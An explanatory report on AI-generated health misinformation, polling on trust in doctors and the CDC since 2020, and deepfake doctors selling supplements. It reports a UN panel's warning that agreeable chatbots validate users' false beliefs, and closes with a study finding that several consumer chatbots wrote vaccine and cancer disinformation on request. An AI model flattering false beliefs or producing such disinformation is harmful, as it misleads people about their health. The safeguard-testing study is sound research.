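# AI-Generated Health Misinformation and Public Trust in Medical Institutions

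## What trust, misinformation and health chatbots mean

AI-generated health misinformation is false health information that an artificial intelligence system produces, either by mistake while answering a question or because someone uses the system to create it. It can lead people to make harmful choices and may also weaken their trust in medical institutions, meaning the medical profession, hospitals, and public health agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The same systems also provide much sound medical information, so their overall effect on trust is an open question.

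A parent whose child is due for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might ask a chatbot whether the vaccine causes autism. It does not. The idea goes back to a 1990s study that the journal later retracted. A good answer explains this and gives the evidence, while a bad one presents the question as unsettled or reinforces a fear already present in the parent's question. Either answer may change what the parent believes about the vaccine, then whether they have the child vaccinated, and also their opinion of the doctor who recommended it.

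Many parents are unsure enough that an answer could influence them. KFF (2026), a US non-profit that does health policy research and polling, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 66% had heard the autism claim. Among parents, 36% called it probably or definitely true. The share was 57% among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine and 30% among those who had kept up. For each of the four vaccine myths in the poll, at least half of adults chose "probably true" or "probably false". KFF calls this group the malleable middle.

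### False claims and how a chatbot comes to make them

Health misinformation is a health claim that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the speaker's intent. Health disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads to mislead people. A worried relative who forwards the claim that vaccines cause autism is spreading misinformation, while a supplement seller who posts a video of an invented doctor repeating it is spreading disinformation. A deepfake clinician is AI-made audio or video that imitates a real doctor or invents one, as in the seller's video.

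Some researchers define misinformation more broadly. Nan (2026), in the research review *Generative AI and health misinformation*, also counts claims that are misleading or that no evidence supports. The two definitions differ on claims that have been neither proved nor refuted. Polling has the same problem. KFF (2026) labels its list of claims "false or unproven", and the list includes the claim that taking Tylenol in pregnancy raises the risk of autism. The narrower definition still covers a passage in which every sentence is true, if a reader would draw a conclusion from it that contradicts the evidence.

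A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word. They then train it further on people's judgements of its answers. To answer a question, the program computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It does not look claims up unless the developers have added a search step. Nan describes the underlying logic as language prediction and not factual verification. This process produces fluent text, but the text is accurate only to the extent that the true statement is also the likely one, so a wrong answer can read as well as a right one.

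Researchers use the term hallucination for content a model generates that no source or established evidence supports. Nan distinguishes two forms. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source material, as when a chatbot summarises a vaccine leaflet and gets the dose wrong. If the chatbot adds a study that is not in the leaflet and that nobody can trace, the hallucination is extrinsic.

KFF's *Three in Ten Adults Turn to Social Media or AI* recounts an experiment in which researchers invented a skin condition, "bixonimania", and uploaded fake papers about it to a preprint server, which hosts papers before peer review. Several major chatbots then described the condition as real, and some recommended medical care for it. KFF's account does not name the chatbots or their versions, so the case shows how chatbots can spread misinformation but not how often any current model does so. It also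 shows that adding a search step does not solve this problem, since a chatbot that finds and cites a fake paper will repeat its claims.

Developers can reduce such errors in several ways, including grounding, which makes a chatbot draw its answer from chosen documents and cite them. According to Nan, findings from earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones, but the safeguards work unevenly across models, topics and phrasings. Phrasing matters particularly for the parent. KFF (2026) reports a warning from a United Nations scientific panel that highly agreeable AI systems can validate a user's beliefs whether or not they are accurate. The parent would invite agreement more by asking "My son changed after his vaccine, it was the vaccine, wasn't it?" than by asking "Does the vaccine cause autism?"

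A medical assistant is a chatbot that a company offers or adapts for health questions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. Many people ask general chatbots health questions instead, and much of the polling on "AI tools" does not separate the two.

### Trust, warranted trust and reliance

Trust is the willingness to rely on a person or body that one cannot fully check, in the expectation that it is competent and honest. Most people also expect good will. A parent cannot rerun the vaccine trials, so must judge whether the pediatrician knows the evidence, would report it truthfully, and cares about the child. Trust can be stronger in one respect than in another. In January 2026, KFF found that 46% of Americans had at least some confidence in the federal health agencies to ensure that vaccines are safe and effective, 38% to base decisions on science, and 34% to act independently.

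Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the trusted person, institution or tool is. A parent who believes everything a chatbot produces trusts it too much, even when its answer about a vaccine happens to be right, and a parent who dismisses a competent pediatrician trusts the doctor too little. A higher trust score in a poll is therefore good news only if the doctor, agency or chatbot is reliable enough to warrant it.

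Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer, or changing one's own answer because of it. People often rely on what they say they distrust. KFF cites a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* on a 2024 national survey of this kind of behaviour on social media. In the survey, 78% of social media users regarded health information there as false or misleading, but 21.6% had made at least one health decision because of something they saw there. A poll about attitudes to chatbots can therefore leave out much of their influence.

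People can also trust a family doctor while doubting the profession, the local hospital or the CDC, and pollsters ask about these differently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asks how confident people are that their own provider and agencies such as the CDC give the public trustworthy information about public health. KFF asks about trust in a source to provide reliable health information. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) lists "the medical system" among institutions that include banks and Congress. Research!America's *How much confidence do you have in each of the following* (2026) measures good will with a question about acting in the respondent's best interest. Confidence in medical associations is a rough stand-in for trust in the profession as a whole, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies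 falls for 2nd year* gives figures for several of them.

| Object of trust | Pollster or outlet | What people rated | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own provider | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Gives trustworthy public health information | 87% very or somewhat confident |
| The profession, through the American Medical Association | Becker's Hospital Review | Gives trustworthy public health information | 73% confident |
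| The medical system | Gallup | Confidence in the institution | 28% "a great deal" or "quite a lot" |
| Public health officials | Research!America | Act in your best interest | 70.5% "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |
| The CDC | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Gives trustworthy public health information | 61% very or somewhat confident |
| The CDC | KFF | Provides reliable health information | 51% at least "a fair amount" |

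The gap between 87% and 28% is partly real, because people know their own doctor but meet "the medical system" through bills, waiting times and the news. It also comes partly from the answer scale. Gallup offers "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" and "very little", and its headline figure of 28% leaves out the 39% who chose "some". Including them would raise the figure to 67%.

Trust in hospitals is harder to isolate. The COVID States Project, a survey run by several US universities, asks how much people trust "hospitals and doctors" to do what is right, so a single question covers the building, its management and physicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* (2026) reanalyzed that project's data and found that the size of the decline depends on the cut-off. Before 2023, the share with "a lot" of trust in hospitals and doctors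 fell by 22 percentage points, whereas the share with "a lot" or "some" fell by 6.

People can trust some staff at an agency more than others. In an Annenberg poll from early 2026, reported by KFF, 67% of Americans were confident that career scientists at the federal health agencies provide trustworthy information, compared with 43% for the agencies' leaders.

### Who asks AI about health, and why

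KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a survey of 1,343 US adults, conducted from late February to early March 2026, in which 32% had turned to AI chatbots for health information in the past year, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health. Doctors (80%) and search engines (68%) remained far more common sources, but search results now often include AI summaries, so some people use AI for health information without counting themselves as users. *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, from the public policy organisation Texas 2036, uses the same KFF data to show that 40% of uninsured people had asked AI for health information, compared with 31% of insured people.

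In the May survey, 29% of adults reported using AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, and 20% reported using them at least weekly (KFF, 2026). Another 31% answered "occasionally", which brings the total to about six in ten, nearly twice the share that, three months earlier, had reported any use in the past year. Growth cannot plausibly explain a jump that large. The March poll asked whether people had sought physical or mental health advice within a fixed period, while someone who had asked a single question long ago could answer "occasionally" in May. The monthly figure is therefore a more reliable measure of regular use.

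Among people who had used AI for health, 65% told KFF that wanting quick information or support was a major reason, making speed the most common motive. The comfort of looking things up privately was cited by 36%, and 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. That last use is a form of triage, the decision how urgently a person needs care, and a wrong answer can do direct physical harm. The dangerous error is under-triage, advice that conveys less urgency than the case needs.

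Cost was a major reason for turning to a chatbot for 19% of users, and 18% cited the lack of a regular doctor or an appointment. Both reasons were more common among people with fewer alternatives. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost and 25% cited access, and among users under 30, 29% cited cost and 38% cited access. For these people, a chatbot may not be replacing a doctor's visit, in which case the fair comparison for its answers is a web search or nothing. After asking about physical health, 42% of users did not follow up with a health professional, and after asking about mental health, 58% did not.

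People who have used AI for health information trust it much more than those who have not. KFF found that 69% of people who had used it for physical health information trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to be reliable on that subject, and 62% of those who had used it for mental health information trusted it on mental health. About eight in ten non-users had little or no trust in it. Weighted by group size, these figures imply that roughly a third of all adults trust AI for health information. The survey does not establish whether use builds trust or trusting people become users. Even among those who use AI for physical health information, 31% do not consider it reliable. In May, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI, compared with 80% for information from a doctor.

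British figures are lower, and the questions are again different. In an Ipsos poll for the Academy of Medical Sciences, 16% of UK adults called AI tools a regular source of health information, rising to 24% of those aged 25 to 34 and 28% of people from ethnic minority backgrounds. Only 13% considered AI-generated health information trustworthy. AI tools were the most trusted source for 1%, compared with 49% for their GP, or family doctor, and 37% for the National Health Service website. While 69% thought it hard for the public to spot misleading health information, 28% found it hard themselves.

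### From an answer to a decision

As the parent's case shows, harm or benefit would pass from content or an answer to a belief about a claim, then to trust in the people and bodies that take a position on that claim, and then to behaviour such as vaccinating, delaying or staying away from a clinic. Each step can fail. The parent may read a false answer and not believe it, or believe it and still take the doctor's advice. The middle step is called trust spillover, a change in trust in an institution caused by a change in belief about one claim. If the parent concludes that the vaccine is dangerous, the pediatrician who recommended it starts to look incompetent or dishonest, and so does the agency that sets the vaccine schedule.

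Distrust of doctors can also come before chatbot use. Among adults who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% leaned towards believing the autism claim, against 20% of those who never did. The link between AI use and the vaccine myths held after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. But KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider* (2026) also found that 39% of adults without a trusted provider leaned towards the claim, against 24% of those with one. Someone who already distrusts doctors has reason both to ask a chatbot and to believe the myth, so a single survey would show the same correlation even if the chatbot's answers had been entirely accurate.

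One view is that AI speeds the loss of trust because it makes false claims easy to produce and, as Yvonne Doyle, a former medical director of Public Health England, told the Academy of Medical Sciences, can mislead more convincingly than earlier forms of misinformation. Another is that AI can repair trust, since a patient, well-grounded chatbot could correct a false belief as it forms and, in Doyle's words, "help direct people to trusted sources". A third view is that AI is a minor cause compared with politics, cost and access. Its supporters can point out that confidence in people's own providers was almost the same in August 2026 (87%) as in September 2024 (88%), even though AI use grew fast in between, while confidence in the federal agencies fell during a change of political leadership.

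## How trust in doctors and health agencies has changed since 2020

Trust in American doctors fell mostly in the first three years of the COVID-19 pandemic and has held fairly steady since. Trust in federal health agencies also fell during the pandemic, then dropped again from early 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two declines, so any claim that AI has weakened trust has to be consistent with this timing.

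### Doctors and hospitals

The most cited figures for the initial decline come from *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 24 waves of the COVID States Project's online survey, with 443,455 respondents. In April 2020, 71.5% of US adults had "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals. By January 2024 only 40.1% did, and the share had fallen in every demographic group.

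Respondents could choose "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "not at all", and most of those who left the top answer seem to have moved down one step, so the drop does not mean that three in ten Americans turned against their doctors. In the spring and summer of 2023, 42% of the sample chose "a lot", 47% chose "some" and only 11% chose either of the lower answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's reanalysis reflects the same movement, since the fall is smaller when the top two answers are counted together.

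The drop from "a lot" of trust to "some" may still matter for health. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and income, Perlis and colleagues found that people with "a lot" of trust had 4.9 times the odds of having had a COVID-19 vaccine as people with no trust, and people with "some" trust had 2.5 times the odds. (Odds here are the share vaccinated divided by the share not vaccinated.)

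April 2020 was also an unusual starting point, because the pandemic had just raised people's opinion of doctors. Perlis and colleagues cite Gallup polls in which 65% of Americans rated doctors' ethics high or very high in 2019, 77% in 2020 and 56% in 2023. The 2023 figure is 21 points below 2020 but 9 below 2019.

The researchers changed their question partway through. Before August 2022 they asked how far people trusted doctors and hospitals "to do the right thing to handle the current coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak", and afterwards "to do what is right". In mid-2023 they asked 4,001 people both versions and found a correlation of 0.76 between the answers. The two versions could still yield different percentages, so some of the fall in trust might come from the new wording, although trust was already falling before the change. The respondents were also paid volunteers from online panels,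 and weighting for age, education and region cannot correct for whatever makes someone join a panel.

People's trust in their own doctor is much higher and has hardly changed. In July 2026, KFF found that 86% of adults trusted their own doctor at least "a fair amount" for reliable health information, about the same as in January. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 82% to 87% trusted their own providers in 2021 and 2022, when it asked only about COVID-19, and 87% did in August 2026. Trust in the medical system as a whole has done worse, reaching a new low of 28% in Gallup's June 2026 poll, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026).

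In December 2025, a reporter asked Marty Makary, then commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about falling trust in his agency. Makary cited figures from Perlis and colleagues on the decline in trust in doctors, implying that Americans were losing faith in health care generally and that the agencies' new leaders were not to blame. Annenberg's researchers replied that most of the decline in trust in doctors happened during the pandemic. According to Medical Economics (2026), trust in primary care providers was flat from 2023 onwards in both Annenberg's data and the data Makary cited. The gap between confidence in providers and confidence in the federal agencies doubled during 2025.

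### The CDC and the two parties

KFF has polled on trust in the CDC throughout the period, but its question has changed. KFF president Drew Altman recalled in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* that 85% of Americans, and 90% of Republicans, trusted the agency in 2020. KFF was then asking about information on the new virus, and it later asked about COVID-19 vaccines and then about vaccines in general. KFF pollsters Hamel and Kearney (2026) warn in a note to the trend line in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* that the wording changes over time. Trust has clearly fallen, but part of the drop from 85% to today's figures comes from asking about a more divisive subject.

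The share of adults with at least a fair amount of trust in the CDC for reliable vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% two years later, TechTarget reported. It was 47% in a KFF poll conducted in mid-January 2026 and published in February. KFF's July 2026 figure of 51% isn't directly comparable because that question was about reliable health information, and someone can trust the agency on food poisoning or heart disease but doubt it on vaccines. KFF describes trust in the CDC for health information as steady since January.

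The national figure does not show the large changes within each party. Among Democrats, trust in the CDC for vaccine information fell from 88% in September 2023 to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. The largest change among Republicans came earlier, during the pandemic. About 51% of Republicans trusted the agency in April 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*, and 43% did in January 2026.

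A second poll found a much larger change. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), published in June with the de Beaumont Foundation, 50% of adults trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. The figure had been around 75% since 2022. Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, while it rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. The Republican increase is small enough to be sampling error, and KFF's vaccine question did not show one.

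The gap between 34% of Democrats in one poll and 55% in the other, taken about two months apart, is more likely to come from the questions than from the samples. Harvard asked about the CDC's *recommendations*, which its political leaders can change, while KFF asked about the reliability of its information. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026), respondents made a similar distinction between the agencies' staff and their leaders. Both pollsters drew most or all of their respondents from the same panel. Harvard also counted people who lean towards a party as members of it, but this should, if anything, reduce partisan differences.

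| Who asked | What people rated | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues | Doctors and hospitals, "a lot" of trust (wording changed in 2022) | 71.5%, April 2020 | 40.1%, January 2024 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Own provider, trustworthy public health information | 88%, September 2024 | 87%, August 2026 |
| KFF | CDC, reliable vaccine information | 63%, September 2023 | 47%, January 2026 |
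| KFF | CDC, reliable health information | About the same, January 2026 | 51%, July 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Confidence in the CDC, FDA and National Institutes of Health | 74–76%, February 2024 | 60–62%, February 2026 |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | CDC's health recommendations | 77%, spring 2025 | 50%, March–April 2026 |

The main change at the CDC between 2024 and 2026 was its leadership. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, his health secretary. Gallup finds that the gap between the parties' views of the presidency varies widely with who holds the office. Americans may now treat the CDC the same way, but that would not fully explain the polls, because Republicans' trust in the agency did not rise as fast as Democrats' trust fell. Many Republicans seem to trust Kennedy but not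 the CDC, which he oversees. In KFF's July poll, 64% of Republicans trusted him for reliable health information, but only 49% trusted the agency.

The other reading is that people were responding to what the agency did. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases it routinely vaccinates children against from 17 to 11, which made the US an outlier among similar countries. It had already changed its web page on vaccines and autism. In the Harvard poll, 68% of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs influenced the agencies' recommendations too much. Some loss of trust is warranted if an agency's advice moves away from the evidence, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the public has become less reasonable. Both readings are probably partly right, since partisans also disagree about whether the new advice is an improvement.

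### Other countries

Since 2025, trust in health agencies has fallen in the United States but not worldwide. Edelman (2026), a communications firm that polls on trust every year, surveyed about 1,000 adults online in each of 16 countries in late February and March 2026. On average, 69% trusted their national health authorities to do what is right, the same as the year before. The US figure was 51%, down 9 points and the lowest of the 16. Trust in the agencies that regulate drugs, vaccines and medical devices fell 11 points in the US, to 41%, also the lowest, but rose 9 points in Canada, to 69%, and 12 points in South Africa, to 56%.

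In China, by contrast, trust in national health authorities fell 13 points and trust in hospitals fell 11, though both stayed above 70%. Trust in US hospitals fell 4 points to 74%, which was not a statistically significant change by Edelman's test.

Edelman also asked whom people trust to tell the truth about health. Across the 16 countries, 80% trusted their own doctor, down 2 points, and 73% trusted medical scientists and experts, down 4. Trust fell for nearly every group that year, including friends and family, down 9 points, and journalists, down 6.

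The pandemic did not leave trust in doctors permanently lower everywhere. Ipsos' *Doctors and scientists are seen as the world's most trustworthy professions* (2022) reports that trust in doctors across 22 countries had fallen six points from its 2021 high, but only to its pre-pandemic level.

The academic evidence is better on levels of trust than on trends. Heinz (2026), in *Predictors of low trust in national healthcare systems in 30 countries*, analysed survey answers collected from 40,392 people between 2021 and 2024. Confidence in the national health system was highest in Scandinavia. The US was among the countries with lower confidence, along with Poland, Suriname, Russia and Japan. Heinz compared people at one point in time, so the study can identify who distrusts a health system but not what caused their distrust.

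### What might have caused the declines

The evidence on why trust has changed consists mostly of timing, comparisons between groups, and people's own explanations, because researchers cannot randomly assign events such as a pandemic or the appointment of a health secretary.

The main evidence that the handling of COVID-19 reduced trust is timing. Trust in doctors and the CDC fell during the pandemic, and trust in the CDC fell most among Republicans, who were also more hostile to COVID-19 vaccines. Gallup's analysts list a backlash against COVID-19 policies among the reasons for declining confidence in the medical system, but this is their interpretation, not a tested finding. The virus alone cannot explain the decline, because trust in physicians rose markedly during the pandemic in a large Chinese study cited by Perlis and colleagues. Party politics does not fully explain it either. Perlis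 and colleagues' American data linked lower trust in doctors to lower income, less education, Black race and rural residence, and those links hardly changed after adjusting for party. None of this evidence separates the effects of school closures, vaccine mandates and changing advice on masks.

Political control of the agencies is a better supported explanation for the loss of trust, because trust in the agencies can be compared with trust in doctors. If Americans had lost faith in medical expertise generally in 2025, confidence in their own doctors should have dropped too, and it did not. In the Harvard poll, trust in state health departments fell 14 points and trust in local ones 12, about half the CDC's 27-point drop. KFF also asked the half of adults who had heard about the new vaccine schedule how it affected their trust in the federal health agencies. Some 53% said they trusted the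 agencies less, 14% said more, and 33% said it made no difference. Kennedy had predicted that the change would "rebuild trust in public health". The comparison with doctors is stronger evidence than the KFF answers because it does not rely on people's own accounts of what changed their minds, which are not very reliable. A Democrat who already distrusted Kennedy, for example, might well blame the schedule.

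Complaints about doctors and hospitals more often involve money and access. Perlis and colleagues asked people to explain their level of trust in doctors and hospitals, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to sort the answers of 200 who reported the lowest trust. The most common reason was financial motives (35%), followed by poor care or negligence (27.5%). The complaint about financial motives is more about whether the doctor is on the patient's side than about the size of the bill.

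Heinz found a similar pattern. People who had gone without needed treatment in the past year because of cost, waiting lists or lack of time had 1.3 times the odds of low trust in the health system. The association seems stronger among people dissatisfied with their last treatment, who had 2.4 times the odds.

Ewald, Bellettiere and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 621,000 Facebook users in 21 countries in spring 2023 for *Association Between Trust in Health Care Professionals and Health Care Access*. In every country, people who trusted health professionals had lower odds of delayed care. Distrust may keep people from seeking care, but difficulty getting care may also cause distrust. A single survey cannot separate the two effects.

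Income differences within a country explain little of the variation in trust in doctors and nurses. Henking (2026), in *What shapes trust in healthcare?*, used a 2020 survey of 111 countries and found that the richest fifth of a country's people rated their trust only 0.04 points higher than the poorest fifth did, on a four-point scale. Among middle- and high-income countries, trust rose strongly with national income, but this was not true among the poorest countries. Lower corruption also went with noticeably higher trust.

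The argument that most directly connects declining trust with AI centers on cost and access. *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking* (Heumann and Steinhubl, 2026) compares two long trends. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the people running medicine fell by about 13 points between 1990 and 2022, to 33%. Over roughly the same decades, looking up health questions online became normal, and the share of US adults who went online first rose from 61% in 2008 to 74% by 2017.

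Heumann and Steinhubl think it unlikely that either trend directly caused the other, and propose that both have common roots. The public judges the health system largely on cost and access, and it performs badly on both, while the internet is cheap and always available. They also cite a survey in which at least three quarters of patients who distrusted their doctor gave reasons other than medical knowledge or advice, such as too little time (25%) or not listening (14%). Online communities and influencers can supply the missing attention, but sometimes also spread misinformation and hostility to doctors, which can deepen the distrust. Chatbots are as cheap and available as the rest of the internet and far better at answering the individual person, so on this account they should draw even more people away from the clinic as their first stop.

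The argument explains well why someone without a regular doctor would ask a chatbot. However, it comes from a perspective article with no new data, and almost any two things that changed steadily over 25 years will correlate. KFF's polling partly supports it, since poorer AI users cited cost and lack of access more often than others did, but the most common motive overall was speed. Problems with cost and access also change slowly, so they could explain a long decline in trust and its generally low level in the US, but hardly a 27-point drop in trust in the CDC within a year.

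The evidence on social media is more limited. Perlis and colleagues describe how the internet amplified public figures, and even some physicians, who urged people to distrust public health experts, so it plausibly contributed to the fall in trust during the pandemic. KFF finds that frequent users of social media for health information, like frequent users of AI, are more likely to lean towards vaccine myths, but this does not establish which came first. Social media was already popular in early 2020, when trust in the CDC stood at 85%, so its existence alone cannot explain the fall, though what circulated on it during the pandemic might.

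### What the arrival of chatbots could explain

Chatbots could not have caused most of the pandemic-era decline in trust in doctors and the CDC, because it happened before ChatGPT's public release.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and Heumann and Steinhubl cite a survey from early 2025 in which half the population used such systems. According to Annenberg's reanalysis, trust in doctors and in the federal agencies changed by six points or less in 2023 and 2024, the two years after the release. A large and rapid effect of chatbots on trust should have been visible by then, but a small effect, or harmful and helpful effects that cancelled each other out, might not have been.

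The losses of trust since 2025 do not look like an effect of chatbots, although the timing fits AI better than it does for earlier losses. Regular use of AI for health information was growing quickly by then, but chatbots would have had to reduce trust in the CDC among Democrats and not Republicans, and trust in the agencies but not in people's own doctors. International data do not support the idea either. About 35% of people in the 16 countries Edelman surveyed used AI to manage their health in early 2026, yet average trust in national health authorities had not changed in a year.

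The size of the drop is also hard to explain by AI alone. Suppose chatbots lowered trust only among the people who asked them about health, about 32% of adults in KFF's March 2026 report. Trust among those users would have had to fall 84 points to produce the 27-point national drop, and it presumably started near the national figure of 77%. If the effect extended to everyone who uses AI for health even occasionally, about six in ten adults, the required fall would be 45 points. More than half of the users who trusted the CDC would still have had to stop trusting it within a year because of AI.

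This calculation leaves out AI-made content that reaches people through social media or search results without their ever opening a chatbot. It also covers only trust in agencies, and other kinds of confidence have changed differently. Edelman asked people whether they were confident that they could find answers to health questions and make informed decisions. Across the nine countries with a long enough record, 51% agreed in 2026, down from 61% in 2025, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 countries surveyed. No single government's health policy can explain such a widespread drop. A large amount of conflicting information, some of it from AI, might explain it, although Edelman did not test that.

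National polls would also miss an effect confined to a minority. About 20% of US adults use AI for health information every week. If AI had lowered their trust in doctors by 10 points and left everyone else's unchanged, the national figure would have fallen by 2 points, within the 3-point margin of error of KFF's January poll.

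## How AI is used to make false health content and how much of it people see

Much of the false health content that people make with AI spreads on social media, where viewers have not asked a question and often cannot tell how a video was made. Unlike a chatbot's mistaken answers, this content is deliberately deceptive, and the aim usually seems to be money. A common format is a video in which a doctor appears to recommend a supplement.

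### How a fake doctor comes to sell a supplement

David Taylor-Robinson, a professor and children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, does not use TikTok. In August 2025 a colleague emailed to ask him, "Are you aware you are on TikTok?" According to *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, someone had altered footage of a real conference talk he gave. The altered video showed him discussing "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause in which a woman who is too hot at night sticks one leg out from under the blanket.

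People who make these videos start with a claim that many viewers recognise in themselves or want to be true. One viewer wrote under the thermometer leg video, "Exactly what I'm going through." Other makers choose frightening illnesses that medicine can't cure quickly. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, identifies Facebook accounts promoting "miracle" cures for cancer, dementia and diabetes.

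AI can write false health articles in very little time. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used a publicly available language model to produce 102 false articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes, averaging about 170 words each, in 65 minutes. Other tools produced 20 realistic images to go with them in under two minutes. Another test showed that models could write for particular groups of readers and add scientific-looking references and invented testimonials from patients and clinicians.

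The maker then needs someone to deliver the script, and can either imitate a real clinician or invent one. Baydili and colleagues call the resulting credibility "synthetic authority". Imitation requires footage, which is available for many doctors because they have spoken at conferences or on podcasts. The account that imitated Taylor-Robinson also posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, a former chief executive of Public Health England, apparently based on a talk at the same conference. Elsewhere, Full Fact found fakes of Sean Mackey, a professor of anesthesiology at Stanford, and what looked like fakes of the late television doctor Michael Mosley. The person imitated does not have to be a doctor. One video seems to show the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich discussing menopause in both an American and a British accent.

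Fakes of invented doctors are often cruder than fakes of real ones. Maldita.es found 37 accounts that posed as doctors, with white coats, stethoscopes and names such as "Dr Rafael Vega" and "Mr Doctor". One account called itself "Dra Barbara" but had "Dr K. Smith" in its profile picture. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* describes a video in which the sign under a Mayo Clinic logo reads "merntal hesalth clinic". Invented doctors lack a real doctor's reputation, but there is also no impersonated person to find the video and complain.

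Makers of false health content post it in bulk. Maldita.es identified 232 Facebook accounts and pages, in English and Spanish, that published AI-made health advice, with more than 81.5 million followers in total. Besides doctors, they featured invented grandparents and healers. All 29 Spanish-language accounts posing as doctors published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% of them published unsupported claims about cancer.

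Finally, the videos promote a product. The fake Taylor-Robinson recommended a menopause probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplement company, and directed viewers to a link in the account's profile. Wellness Nest runs an affiliate programme, which pays people to share links that lead to sales, and some of the links on accounts posting deepfakes contained what looked like referral codes. Full Fact also found a blog explaining how to earn money from the company by making deepfake videos. Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it, but did not answer when asked whether the links belonged to its affiliate programme or had generated sales. Another fake doctor, on Facebook, asked viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive an ebook on fruits that "starve" cancer.

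Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims, looked at English-language TikTok accounts with AI-generated doctors and found several that promoted no product. These accounts may have been building an audience to sell to later, or earning money from views.

Full Fact did not check the health claims in the menopause videos, so these cases show only that the speaker was fake. Viewers who trust the recommendation because a professor seems to make it are still deceived, even if the probiotic is harmless. The cancer videos are clearer examples of health misinformation, since there is no evidence that any fruit can starve or cure cancer.

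### What happens when a doctor complains

TikTok was slow to act on the Taylor-Robinson videos. When the university reported them, TikTok found no violation. After the professor and his children reported them, it decided they broke its rules but only limited their reach. It banned the account after Full Fact emailed on 24 September, about six weeks after the colleague's message. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

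Other companies did less. Google, which owns YouTube, added an "altered or synthetic content" label to the videos Full Fact had flagged. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact saw no sign that it had acted on the accounts in question. X had not replied when Full Fact published.

In May 2026, a Facebook advertisement appeared to show the New Zealand eye specialist Divya Perumal telling a well-known television journalist about a treatment that could reverse glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), a blog post, Perumal could not report it to Meta because the form asked for a web address that the paid advertisement did not have. Pelley (2026), in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*, found that Canadian doctors had no clear way to get deepfake videos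 taken down. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) gives a first-hand account from Kenya of an apparently AI-made doctor on TikTok who recommended herbal supplements for polycystic ovary syndrome.

These cases probably make the platforms look worse than they are on average, because a fake that a platform removes within an hour rarely makes the news. No platform has published figures on how often it removes fakes that quickly.

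### Which chatbots write disinformation on request

Developers train chatbots to refuse some harmful requests, and companies add filters that screen prompts and responses. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these safeguards block health disinformation.

The researchers sent the same 90 requests to six consumer chatbots between 27 and 30 November 2025, using each company's public interface with its default settings and starting a new conversation for each request. The requests covered six false claims: that sunscreen causes cancer, that sugar causes cancer, that alkaline diets cure cancer, that vaccines cause autism, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, and that genetically modified foods are a tool of population control. Thirty requests asked for disinformation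 directly and 60 indirectly. Two reviewers classed an answer as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer, and they agreed on every answer.

| Chatbot (model, November 2025) | Disinformation from 30 direct requests | Disinformation from 60 indirect requests | Direct requests in the 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | None produced (Claude 2) |
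| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | Some produced (GPT-4) |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 (97%) | Some produced (PaLM 2, as Bard) |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 (47%) | 46 (77%) | None produced (GPT-4) |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 (47%) | 52 (87%) | Some produced (Llama 2, on HuggingChat) |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 (63%) | 35 (58%) | Not tested |

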